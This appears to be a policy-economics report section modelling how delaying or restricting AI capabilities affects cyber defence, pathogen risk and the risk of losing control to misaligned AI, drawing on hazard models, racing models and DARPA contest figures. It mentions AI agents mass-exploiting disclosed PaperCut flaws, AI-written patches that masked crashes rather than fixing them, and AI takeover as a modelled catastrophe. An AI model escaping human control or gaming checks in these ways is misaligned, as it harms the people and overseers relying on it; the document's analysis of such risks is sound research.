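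The expected number of exploits can be infinite only if the supply of attackers is unlimited, so the sharp boundary is partly a product of the model's assumptions. Cosandal and colleagues also examined a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and there the expected number is always finite. In both versions, if total capacity for discovery and patching is fixed, the defender does best when δ equals μ − γ, since finding more flaws does little good if nobody has time to repair them.

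For much existing software, patching seems to limit defenders more than finding flaws does. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent for smaller batches of carefully selected reports. The programmes also differed in other ways, including the age and severity of the flaws, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole difference. Still, giving such maintainers a better tool for finding flaws would probably add to their backlog of repairs unless they also got help with fixing them.

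The queue model does not include a temporary head start, but two rows of the table suggest what one could achieve. Doubling only discovery and patching resembles a permanent head start, and doubling everything resembles general release. A temporary head start would move the system from the first case to the second. It would prevent attacks while it lasted and let defenders clear some of the backlog, but the long-run average would depend only on the rates after it ended. For flaws that developers have yet to create, a temporary head start therefore has lasting value only if defenders use it to become permanently faster at finding and repairing them, or to write code with fewer flaws.

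## Defender learning and the relative cost of attack and defence

Defenders who find and repair flaws faster usually spend less on each one, since much of the cost is skilled people's time. The learning curve, a rule from manufacturing, describes how such costs fall with practice. The cost-exchange ratio, from debates about missile defence, is the defender's cost of countering one more attack divided by the attacker's cost of mounting it. Together they give a rough estimate of what defenders gain from a delay.

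### How practice lowers costs

If the first unit costs C₁, the nth unit costs

C₁ × n^(−b),

where b determines how much practice helps. Each doubling of cumulative experience multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b at 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, so if the first repair costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the hundredth about $230.

Suppose that countering an attack initially costs 2.5 times as much as mounting it, and that defenders' experience doubles every six months. These figures, like the 20 percent, are invented. A one-year delay allows two doublings, which bring the cost-exchange ratio down to 2.5 × 0.8², or 1.6. Reaching parity, a ratio of 1, takes about 4.1 doublings, or 25 months.

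Small changes to the assumptions can move that date by years.

| What happens during the delay | Ratio after one year | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' experience doubles every six months | 1.6 | 25 months |
| The same, while attack costs fall 10 percent every six months | 2.0 | 47 months |
| The same, while attack costs fall 20 percent every six months | 2.5 | Never |
| Defenders practise at a steady pace, with constant attack costs | 1.8 | 97 months |
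| Defenders do not practise, with constant attack costs | 2.5 | Never |

Defenders working at a steady pace take so long because the curve depends on experience, not time. For experience to double every six months, they have to make as many repairs in each half-year as in their whole history before it. If they have made 100 repairs and make another 100 every six months, the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two years.

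Defenders learn nothing about a tool if a restriction denies them access to it or they lack the staff to use it, so their costs stay the same.

### The ratio on the day the capability spreads

Suppose that attackers will spend $10 million a year once they have a capability, and that defenders can spend $16 million. If defenders must spend $2.50 to counter each dollar of attack spending, they can counter only 64 percent of the attacks. One year of practice lowers that figure to $1.60, which lets them counter all of the attacks, whereas a two-year delay without practice still leaves 36 percent unopposed.

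The value of a delay also depends on the starting ratio. At the original learning rate, a three-month delay lowers a ratio of 1.1 to just below parity, while a twelve-month delay lowers a ratio of 2.5 only to 1.6. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of its value unless one also knows what defence will cost when the delay ends.

If defenders keep learning at the same rate with or without a restriction, they reach parity after 25 months either way, so a one-year delay shortens the period in which attack is cheaper than defence from 25 months to 13. But if defenders can learn only from real attacks, a delay merely postpones their learning.

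The ratio is most useful for per-actor risk and has little relevance to a first-arrival risk in which a single attack does all the damage.

### Nitze's test

Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, told him in the 1960s to analyse every type of programme for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, from missile interceptors to fallout shelters. Pentagon analysts of the period compared the cost of such defences with the cost of the extra weapons needed to defeat them. If the weapons were cheaper, an opponent could cancel out any new defence by building more weapons.

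Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, used this comparison to set a condition for deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile shield. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he spoke in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 about a ten-year plan that began with a radical reduction in offensive nuclear arms. He set two criteria for the shield. Time magazine reported that it had to be able to survive a direct attack, since it would otherwise be a tempting target. It also had to be cheaper at the margin, meaning that adding defence had to cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it.

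Critics of the shield argued that it would always fail the cost test. The Heritage Foundation's advocacy paper *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* conceded that the critics might have been right in the late 1960s, but argued that cheaper computers and sensors had since moved the cost ratio in the defender's favour.

Unlike a missile interceptor, which can be used only once, a software repair protects against every attacker who would have exploited the same flaw. If a repair costs 2.5 times as much as one attack and four attackers would have exploited that flaw, the ratio of defence cost to attack cost is about 0.6. If each attacker has found a different flaw, the ratio remains 2.5. The ratio for software therefore depends partly on how often attackers find the same flaws, and also on how many organisations have to install the repair, since each bears its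 own cost.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, showed that the balance can change even if neither side gains a technological advantage. They pointed out that the balance is often defined as the ratio of attacker to defender spending that an attacker needs to win, which assumes that this ratio is the same at every level of spending. A border wall is a counterexample. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can walk round it.

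Their model of software has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average and each side's discoveries are random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. Up to the point where a side has found everything, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender invest equally in finding them. With 10 units of effort each, the attacker has nine usable flaws, because the two sides rarely find the same one. The number rises to 25 with 50 units each, then falls to nine with 90 and zero with 100. More investment therefore helps the attacker while the defender's coverage has many gaps, and helps the defender once it has closed most of them.

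A better AI tool for finding flaws has the same effect as both sides searching harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that such tools would tend to favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run. They noted that attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often when using AI tools than when relying on people, which would favour defenders from the start.

Delay can help defenders get past the dangerous middle of this curve. If both sides move from 10 units to 50 together, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25. If defenders have reached 90 units by the time attackers reach 50, the number falls to 5.

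### Software that nobody repairs

This model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Suppose instead that they repair only a share f of those flaws and that attackers can still use the rest. If both sides put in effort x, the attacker has x × (1 − fx/N) usable flaws. When f is half or less, this number keeps rising until every flaw has been found, so the shift to defence never happens.

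Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers fixed between 5 and 26 percent of flaws reported in bulk, which suggests that f, the share of discovered flaws that get fixed, is well below half for some projects. If f is 26 percent and there are 100 flaws, the attacker has about 44 usable flaws when both sides have found half of them, and 74 when both have found them all. If f is 94 percent, the best figure for carefully selected reports, only six remain usable at full discovery. The shift to defence in software therefore depends heavily on how many of the discovered flaws are fixed.

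It also depends on organisations choosing to spend money on defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. A company that doesn't invest gets no benefit, even if a large investment would have worked. The model also leaves out the flaws in new code, which defenders would have to keep up with.

### Missiles and pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that the shift to defence would ever happen for missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Four percent of the missiles then get through, so an attack with 100 missiles lands four and an attack with 1,000 lands 40. The defender could avoid this only by blocking every possible path to the ship, which would take so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

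They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions for the shift can be applied to biology. The shift requires that defenders can cover every point an attacker might use, and that fully covering a point makes it safe. Vaccines and drugs against particular agents meet neither condition well, given the number of possible agents and the distribution delays that Sotos described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

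Defences that do not depend on which pathogen is used come closer to meeting the conditions. Protective equipment, for instance, can work against pathogens that nobody has yet designed, so a stockpile covers many possible attacks. A delay spent building such a stockpile could be worth far more than the same delay spent on vaccines for a few known threats. But nobody appears to have measured a learning curve or a cost-exchange ratio for protective equipment or vaccines.

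### What finding and patching a flaw costs

For software, some of the effort that attack and defence require is now measurable. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme manager, Carney, says that the systems in the semifinal a year earlier patched 15 of 59 flaws and took two hours on average.

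Learning may explain only part of this improvement, because the challenges, rules and budgets also changed between the two rounds, and newer AI models became available. Attackers can use newer models too, so the improvement doesn't necessarily give defenders a better cost-exchange ratio. There is some evidence that practice itself mattered. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three unscored rounds before the final, in which organisers and teams found faults that would otherwise have caused failures. Even so, the systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final.

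DARPA's best-known cost figure is $152 per task. Carney's slides count any success as a task, whether it is a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on a reported flaw or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the cost of a patch. It may also leave out some of the spending. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per task, the total would imply about 2,400 successes, and the language-model spending alone would imply about 540. The smaller number seems more plausible for seven teams and 63 planted flaws. If it is right, $152 excludes the other computing costs, which made up more than three quarters of the total. Dividing the full $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, though this includes the cost of several teams solving the same problem.

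Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler tools on the 63 flaws, which shows the separate steps more clearly. To find flaws, they used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing found 34 flaws in 8,906 processor-hours, or about $13 per flaw at an assumed five cents an hour. A real search would cost more, because the testers ran the fuzzers only on parts of the programs that they knew contained flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute these additional discoveries mainly to language models.

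Writing patches was also cheap. Two AI agents each tried to repair all 63 flaws, starting from an input that triggered each flaw. One cost $119.53 in model use and correctly patched 33 flaws, or $3.62 per correct patch. The other cost $221.69 and correctly patched 31, or $7.15 per correct patch.

### The steps that stay expensive

Reviewers still had to check whether the patches were correct. The first agent's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. They also judged 26 of the second agent's 57 patches wrong. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run. Others changed what the program did, and one gave images the wrong colours at their edges.

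Reviewing the patches took two person-weeks. At an assumed $75 an hour, that costs $6,000, about 18 times the cost of the model time for both agents. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models may make fewer mistakes. But a lower error rate saves little review time if a person still has to read every patch to find the bad ones.

Better automatic checks could reduce this cost. The more accurate teams in the final tested their patches against several crash-triggering inputs, ran more fuzzing afterwards or had a language model review its own work. One team got every patch right, though Zhang and colleagues think this may be partly due to the particular flaws it patched. The two leading teams got about 80 percent of their patches right.

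Installing the finished patch seems to have improved least, though the available figures measure time, not money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official at ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped to run the contest, said that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Cutting the time to write a patch from two hours to 45 minutes makes almost no difference to a wait of 491 days. Even with a cheaper patch, hospitals still have to test the update on equipment that patients depend on and find a time to switch that equipment off.

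Attackers have no equivalent of this work, because they can try an exploit that might not work, which a hospital cannot do with a patch. Cosandal and colleagues cite a report of a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents to attack recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents took under four hours to first run code on a victim's system, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

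The ratio in the original example falls much more slowly if some costs stay fixed. Suppose finding the flaw and writing the patch account for 1.0 of the defender's initial cost of 2.5, and checking and installing the patch account for the other 1.5. If only finding and writing get cheaper, by 20 percent every six months, the ratio after a year is 2.1 instead of 1.6, and it can never fall below 1.5. If only checking and installing get cheaper, at the same rate, the ratio after a year is 2.0, and it can never fall below 1.0.

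If attackers use the same tools and their whole cost also falls by 20 percent every six months, the ratio of defence cost to attack cost rises from 2.5 to 3.3 in a year, even though defence has become cheaper. For a lasting improvement, patches would have to become cheaper to check and install. Maintainers and hospitals could start much of that work without access to the restricted model.

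## Hazard models for slowing the frontier itself

Slowing the frontier delays the creation of a dangerous capability, so nobody has it in the meantime, including the leading developer and defenders. It can therefore reduce first-arrival risk, unlike restrictions that apply only to followers. Restricting a hacking model, by contrast, slows the spread of a capability that at least one developer already has.

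The formal models of slowing the frontier also differ in that they concern an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rather than misuse by criminals or states. The developer's own model creates this danger even if nobody steals or misuses it.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up the longer the frontier stays at that level, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, because the new model may behave in ways its developers have never seen. It depends on how far the frontier moves rather than how fast.

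Suppose a developer takes ten months to reach a certain capability level, the state hazard is a constant 0.05 a month, and the steps along the way add a total of 0.5 to the cumulative hazard. These invented figures give a cumulative hazard of 1.0 and a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. At half speed, the developer takes 20 months. The state hazard's contribution doubles to 1.0 while the steps still add 0.5, so the probability rises to 78 percent.

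The argument for slowing down is that safety research continues during the extra months and makes both kinds of hazard smaller. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines these effects in one hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the most advanced model, and F′ is its rate of increase. The state hazard per month is h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability gained is k(F). S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards at every later capability level.

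### Where the numbers come from

In Gan's scenario, F runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory going at full speed covers this range in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. A safety-case regime, in which the government limits the risk each company may create and independent assessors judge that risk, lowers the chance to 40 percent.

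All three figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. The group offered them only as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of this period and the difficulty of alignment. Others are less pessimistic. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

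Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so Gan inferred it from these judgements. He treated the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but computing power stops growing. For that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would have given 3.6 percent.

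Gan also assumed that state hazard makes up half of the total hazard at full speed, and that three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range. Progress accelerates so much that a laboratory at full speed covers that upper half in about three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it held for a month.

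### When to pause

A short pause adds the state hazard of the current model, w, for each month it lasts. It also removes a fraction m of the hazard still ahead, A. The net saving per month is

m × A − w.

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so pausing early is best. If the laboratory also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

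The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI systems could help with alignment. Gan tested the case for a late pause by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of the early knowledge loses its value for later models. The best time to start the pause then moves to about month nine, but waiting until then gains little, since the pause lowers the probability by 48 percentage points instead of 45. With only one of the two changes, the best time to start is within the first two months or so.

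### If safety research achieves little

The next table varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the models equally dangerous before any safety work. The pause is the 12-month one Gan used to infer productivity. The top row is calculated from Gan's formulas, and the other risk figures come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

| Productivity compared with the inferred value | Risk at full speed | Risk with the pause | Reduction |
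|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| Three quarters | 86% | 60% | 26 points |
| Equal | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| One and a half times | 51% | 15% | 36 points |
| Double | 32% | 6% | 26 points |

The pause helps most when safety research is moderately effective, because researchers learn too little from a year of weak research, while ordinary work removes much of the danger without a pause if the research is strong.

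If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the total risk. Gan considered a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a laboratory's computing power and stretches the period from 18 months to 30. With the full-speed risk still set at 75 percent, the rule raises it to about 80 percent. The increase depends on state hazard's share of the total. By the same formula, the risk would be about 78 percent if that share were a quarter, and about 83 percent if it were three quarters. If all the danger came from the steps, the rule would make no difference.

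Another proposal would let companies use only older models for AI research. If safety research achieves nothing, the restriction raises the risk by 17 points, because much of the delay it causes comes late in the period, when state hazard is highest.

A complete pause at the start is an exception. It lowers the risk by almost five points even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory keeps adding chips during the pause and then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that step hazard does not rise disproportionately with speed. The AI Futures Project warns of a similar burst of progress, in which chips left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement collapses.

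### A ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly that long to catch up if the American frontier halted. Gan set the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times.

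At the inferred productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power is devoted to safety, and the halvings take about 17 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If productivity is less than 57 percent of the inferred value, the halvings take more than 30 months, and the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

A workable policy needs somewhat higher productivity, because the laboratory also has to develop the models. In Gan's version, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows the full-speed path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the rest can still be used for safety. The laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the inferred value, and at that level the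 risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

A ceiling also limits only the monthly rate of catastrophe. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would carry a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the full-speed path. If safety research is half as productive as inferred, a laboratory needs 25 extra months to stay under the ceiling, and its total risk rises by 6.6 percentage points.

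Some of the benefit attributed to delay may be available without it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examined a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without changing when any capability arrives. The policy lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Among the policies Gan tested with the same loss of services, those that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Slowing capability research becomes more attractive when customers have already given up a lot of services.

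### Laboratories in a race

A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its market to a rival. In Gan's racing model, a catastrophe at any of three laboratories destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, because it ignores the others' losses, but it keeps the whole benefit of finishing earlier, including a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

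A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the three laboratories had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the extra month. Following the common rule instead of racing lengthens the time to finish from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent. If the rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent.

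Gan chose the strength of competition to make the laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the model gives no independent evidence that competition makes real laboratories go this fast. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

With state hazard shares of a quarter, a half and three quarters, the common rule leaves risks of 4.6, 5.8 and 7.0 percent. The share seems to matter little in this test, but Gan recalculated the productivity of safety research each time so that a 12-month pause would still lower the risk to 40 percent. A higher share could matter much more if productivity did not rise to compensate.

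If only one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule's. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model. If the audits led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the laboratories would also do more capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

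In Gan's model, more laboratories make the race faster. The risk is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four, even though Gan assumes that an additional laboratory adds no danger at a given speed. When each laboratory adds its own hazard, the total risk also rises with the number of laboratories in every case he calculated.

In the model, the laboratories would slow to the common pace if they immediately published all their capability findings, since none could then get ahead. But publication would also help foreign rivals and anyone seeking to misuse the capability, and the model includes neither. A policy that reduces the danger from racing could therefore increase the per-actor risk from misuse.

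### A rival that does not slow down

The earlier model of a leading country and a follower that learns from it also includes the danger from each country's own AI systems. Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If both race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 percent if both do. The follower's participation makes little difference because the follower would otherwise have spent the year reaching the capability level at which the model starts counting hazard.

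Slowing down late can be worse than racing. A monthly risk ceiling and a requirement to use older models for AI research both lower the danger from the leader's models but raise the global risk. They slow the leader at high capability levels, where the follower can catch up while knowing less about safety. Cutting capability research throughout the period spreads the delay more evenly.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why a slower leader might lose less of its lead than expected. First, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy, an effect the follower equation already includes. Second, American companies are far from able to stop state-backed theft, so if they race ahead, their most capable models could be stolen soon after they are created. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the lead.

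Gan also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the top level, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone else. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 percent risk. If the follower's models remain dangerous until it reaches the top level too, the same pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

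## Weighing forgone benefits and the discount rate

Each month of delay usually reduces the risk of a catastrophe by less than the month before, while legitimate users keep losing the benefits of the withheld model. These forgone benefits limit how long a restriction is worth keeping.

### A stopping rule

Suppose a laboratory has finished a model and can release it at any time. Release brings benefits of b per month from then on, but also carries a one-off probability q of a loss L. While the laboratory waits, people prepare and q falls.

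Waiting another month costs b. In return, the expected loss, q × L, is smaller when it comes, and putting it off for a month is worth a little in itself. At a discount rate of ρ, that second gain is ρ × q × L. The laboratory should therefore keep waiting as long as

monthly fall in q × L > b − ρqL.

In a hypothetical case, L is $10 trillion, q starts at 2 percent and halves every year, b is $5 billion a month, and ρ is 5 percent a year. The expected loss starts at $200 billion. Waiting one month reduces it by about $11 billion, and delaying the remaining loss is worth another $0.8 billion, so the gain exceeds the $5 billion that users lose. After about 16 months, q has fallen to 0.8 percent and the monthly gain from waiting equals the $5 billion loss to users. Releasing the model then is worth about $48 billion more, in present value, than releasing it immediately.

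Immediate release would still be far better than never releasing the model. At a 5 percent discount rate, benefits of $5 billion a month forever have a present value of $1.2 trillion, which exceeds the expected loss whenever q is below 12 percent. A 2 percent risk is therefore worth taking if the only alternative is to withhold the model permanently, but not if the laboratory can release the same model more safely next year.

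Because q halves every year, doubling b or halving L makes the best date exactly 12 months earlier, at about month four.

| Time for q to halve | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | 16 months |
| 2 years | 10 months |
| 3 years | None |

Fast preparation soon removes most of the risk, but if preparation is slow, a month of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the forgone benefits.

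The rule is based only on the next month of delay, so it can fail if preparation advances in jumps. If a repair due in a year would remove nearly all of the risk at once, waiting one month gains almost nothing, but waiting the whole year is well worth it.

In this version the danger comes all at once, as it does with first-arrival risk. If the danger is per-actor, release adds an expected harm of h every month, and waiting is worthwhile as long as h exceeds b. Suppose release would give the capability to 1,000 more people, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is then $8.3 billion a month. If defences halve this harm every year, the laboratory should release the model after about nine months. The discount rate does not affect the decision, because harm and benefit arrive in the same month.

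### What counts as a forgone benefit

Because people already have other models, b includes only the extra value they would get from the withheld model over the best one available to them. Suppose the withheld model would be worth $8 billion a month to its ordinary users, who get $5 billion from what is already available. They lose $3 billion a month. If defenders would also have used the model to prevent $2 billion a month of damage from attacks that happen anyway, b is $5 billion, as in the invented case. An analyst who counted the full $8 billion would put b at $10 billion and recommend release after four months instead of 16.

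A developer's lost revenue is a poor estimate of b. Some of the customers it turns away will pay a competitor instead, so the developer loses revenue but society loses much less. But people often get more value from a model than they pay for it, especially if they can download it for free.

Defensive uses are easy to count twice. If early access would let a hospital repair its systems before attackers get the model, the benefit is counted as a lower q. If it would help the hospital with attacks that are already happening, the benefit belongs in b. Commey's release model also includes a flow of benefits to legitimate users, but the values are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

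The benefit b may also shrink gradually as the alternatives improve, so users would lose less in the later months of a delay than in the early ones. Once a rival publishes an equivalent model, users lose almost nothing from the restriction, but the restriction hardly reduces the danger either.

### Which way the discount rate pushes

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on how the loss is spread over time. The next table varies the discount rate in the invented case. In the middle column, the catastrophe costs $10 trillion all at once. In the last column, it costs $500 billion a year forever, which is also worth $10 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate.

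| Discount rate | Best wait if the loss comes at once | Best wait if the loss lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 months | 43 months |
| 5% | 16 months | 16 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 5 months |

A higher discount rate gives less weight to later years of damage, which reduces the value of preventing a permanent loss. It also makes postponing a loss that comes all at once slightly more attractive. The choice of rate therefore matters a great deal for catastrophes that would leave the world permanently worse off, but very little for those from which it would recover quickly.

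### Learning while waiting

The probability q can fall because people repair their systems, but the best estimate of q can also fall because people learn that the technology is less dangerous than they feared. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology of unknown danger. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

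They also found that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. For example, suppose using a technology a year early gains $40 billion but has a 10 percent chance of doing lasting damage. Waiting a year would reveal the danger in time to avoid it. The damage starts at $10 billion a year and grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 5 percent and a growth rate of 1 percent, its present value is $250 billion, so the expected damage is $25 billion and early use is better. At a growth rate of 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $50 billion while the gain from early use stays at $40 billion, so waiting is better.

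Under the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), the case for adoption also weakens when the old technology improves faster. The same reasoning limits b to the gain over the next-best model.

### Learning only through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) instead assumes that people discover a technology's harms only by using it, so they learn nothing by waiting. In the invented case, if q stays at 2 percent until somebody uses the model, the only gain from waiting is the $0.8 billion a month from postponing the loss, and the laboratory should release the model at once.

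The scale of use also affects how much people learn about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model in general use would have a 20 percent chance each month of causing a visible incident. After six months without an incident, the chance that the model is dangerous falls below 3 percent. With a tenth as many users and a 2 percent monthly chance of an incident, six months without one lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 9 percent. A trial with a few trusted customers may therefore provide little reassurance about what criminals would do with the model, particularly since trusted customers are the least likely to misuse it.

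Rules can also discourage inventors, so that some inventions are never made. Gans cites a finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Losses like these belong in b, but they are much harder to estimate than the losses of people who already want a particular model.

The two models differ partly on which facts are missing. Laboratory tests can show whether an AI model finds software flaws, and a year's delay allows more of these tests. They reveal much less about how many people would misuse it. Releasing it to find out is especially risky if it is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it if many people do.

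### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. It models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. Both time and scale provide information, and the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it ignores some of the harm or captures a large share of the gains.

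The regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and adjusts it as its own evidence comes in. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the maximum. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other policy guarantees society a better result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have.

The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. The regulator then does best by making the firm follow the path the regulator would choose. If the firm knows more and goes slower than the limit, it has found a reason for caution. A reason strong enough to slow down a firm that likes risk is also good enough for society, so the outcome is at least as good as in the first case.

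A tax on development offers no such guarantee. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), showed that the result under a simple tax can be arbitrarily bad for society. The worst case involves what the paper calls weak optimism. If the harm would come as a rare disaster, every month without one makes the firm slightly more confident. It may then keep deciding that the next step is worth the tax when society would prefer it to stop, which a fixed maximum prevents.

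The 2026 paper also showed that, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. An extension of the model allows a dangerous technology to become safe over time, for instance because researchers develop protections, and assumes that making the technology safe gets no easier as it scales up. Waiting then provides both information and protection, and a speed limit is still the best policy.

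These results concern the form of a restriction, not its length. The right maximum depends on the regulator's estimates of harm and benefit, which are the hardest numbers to get. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals beyond the regulator's reach. Publishing an AI model's weights takes it to the largest possible scale in one step, so a gradual speed limit is easier to apply to hosted models.

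### How much extinction risk growth can justify

When faster growth carries a risk of human extinction, its value depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. The economist Charles Jones models this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where a planner decides how long to use an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

A simplified version has a short solution. Let g be the yearly growth that the AI provides and δ the yearly extinction risk. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

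g / δ > v.

If g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and v starts at 6, the planner should use the AI until v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further consumption. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. It then takes 40 years for v to reach 10, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. The justified extinction risk therefore differs by a factor of more than seven between these two assumptions about utility, neither of which is extreme. The discount rate makes no difference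 here, because the extra consumption and the loss from extinction would both last forever.

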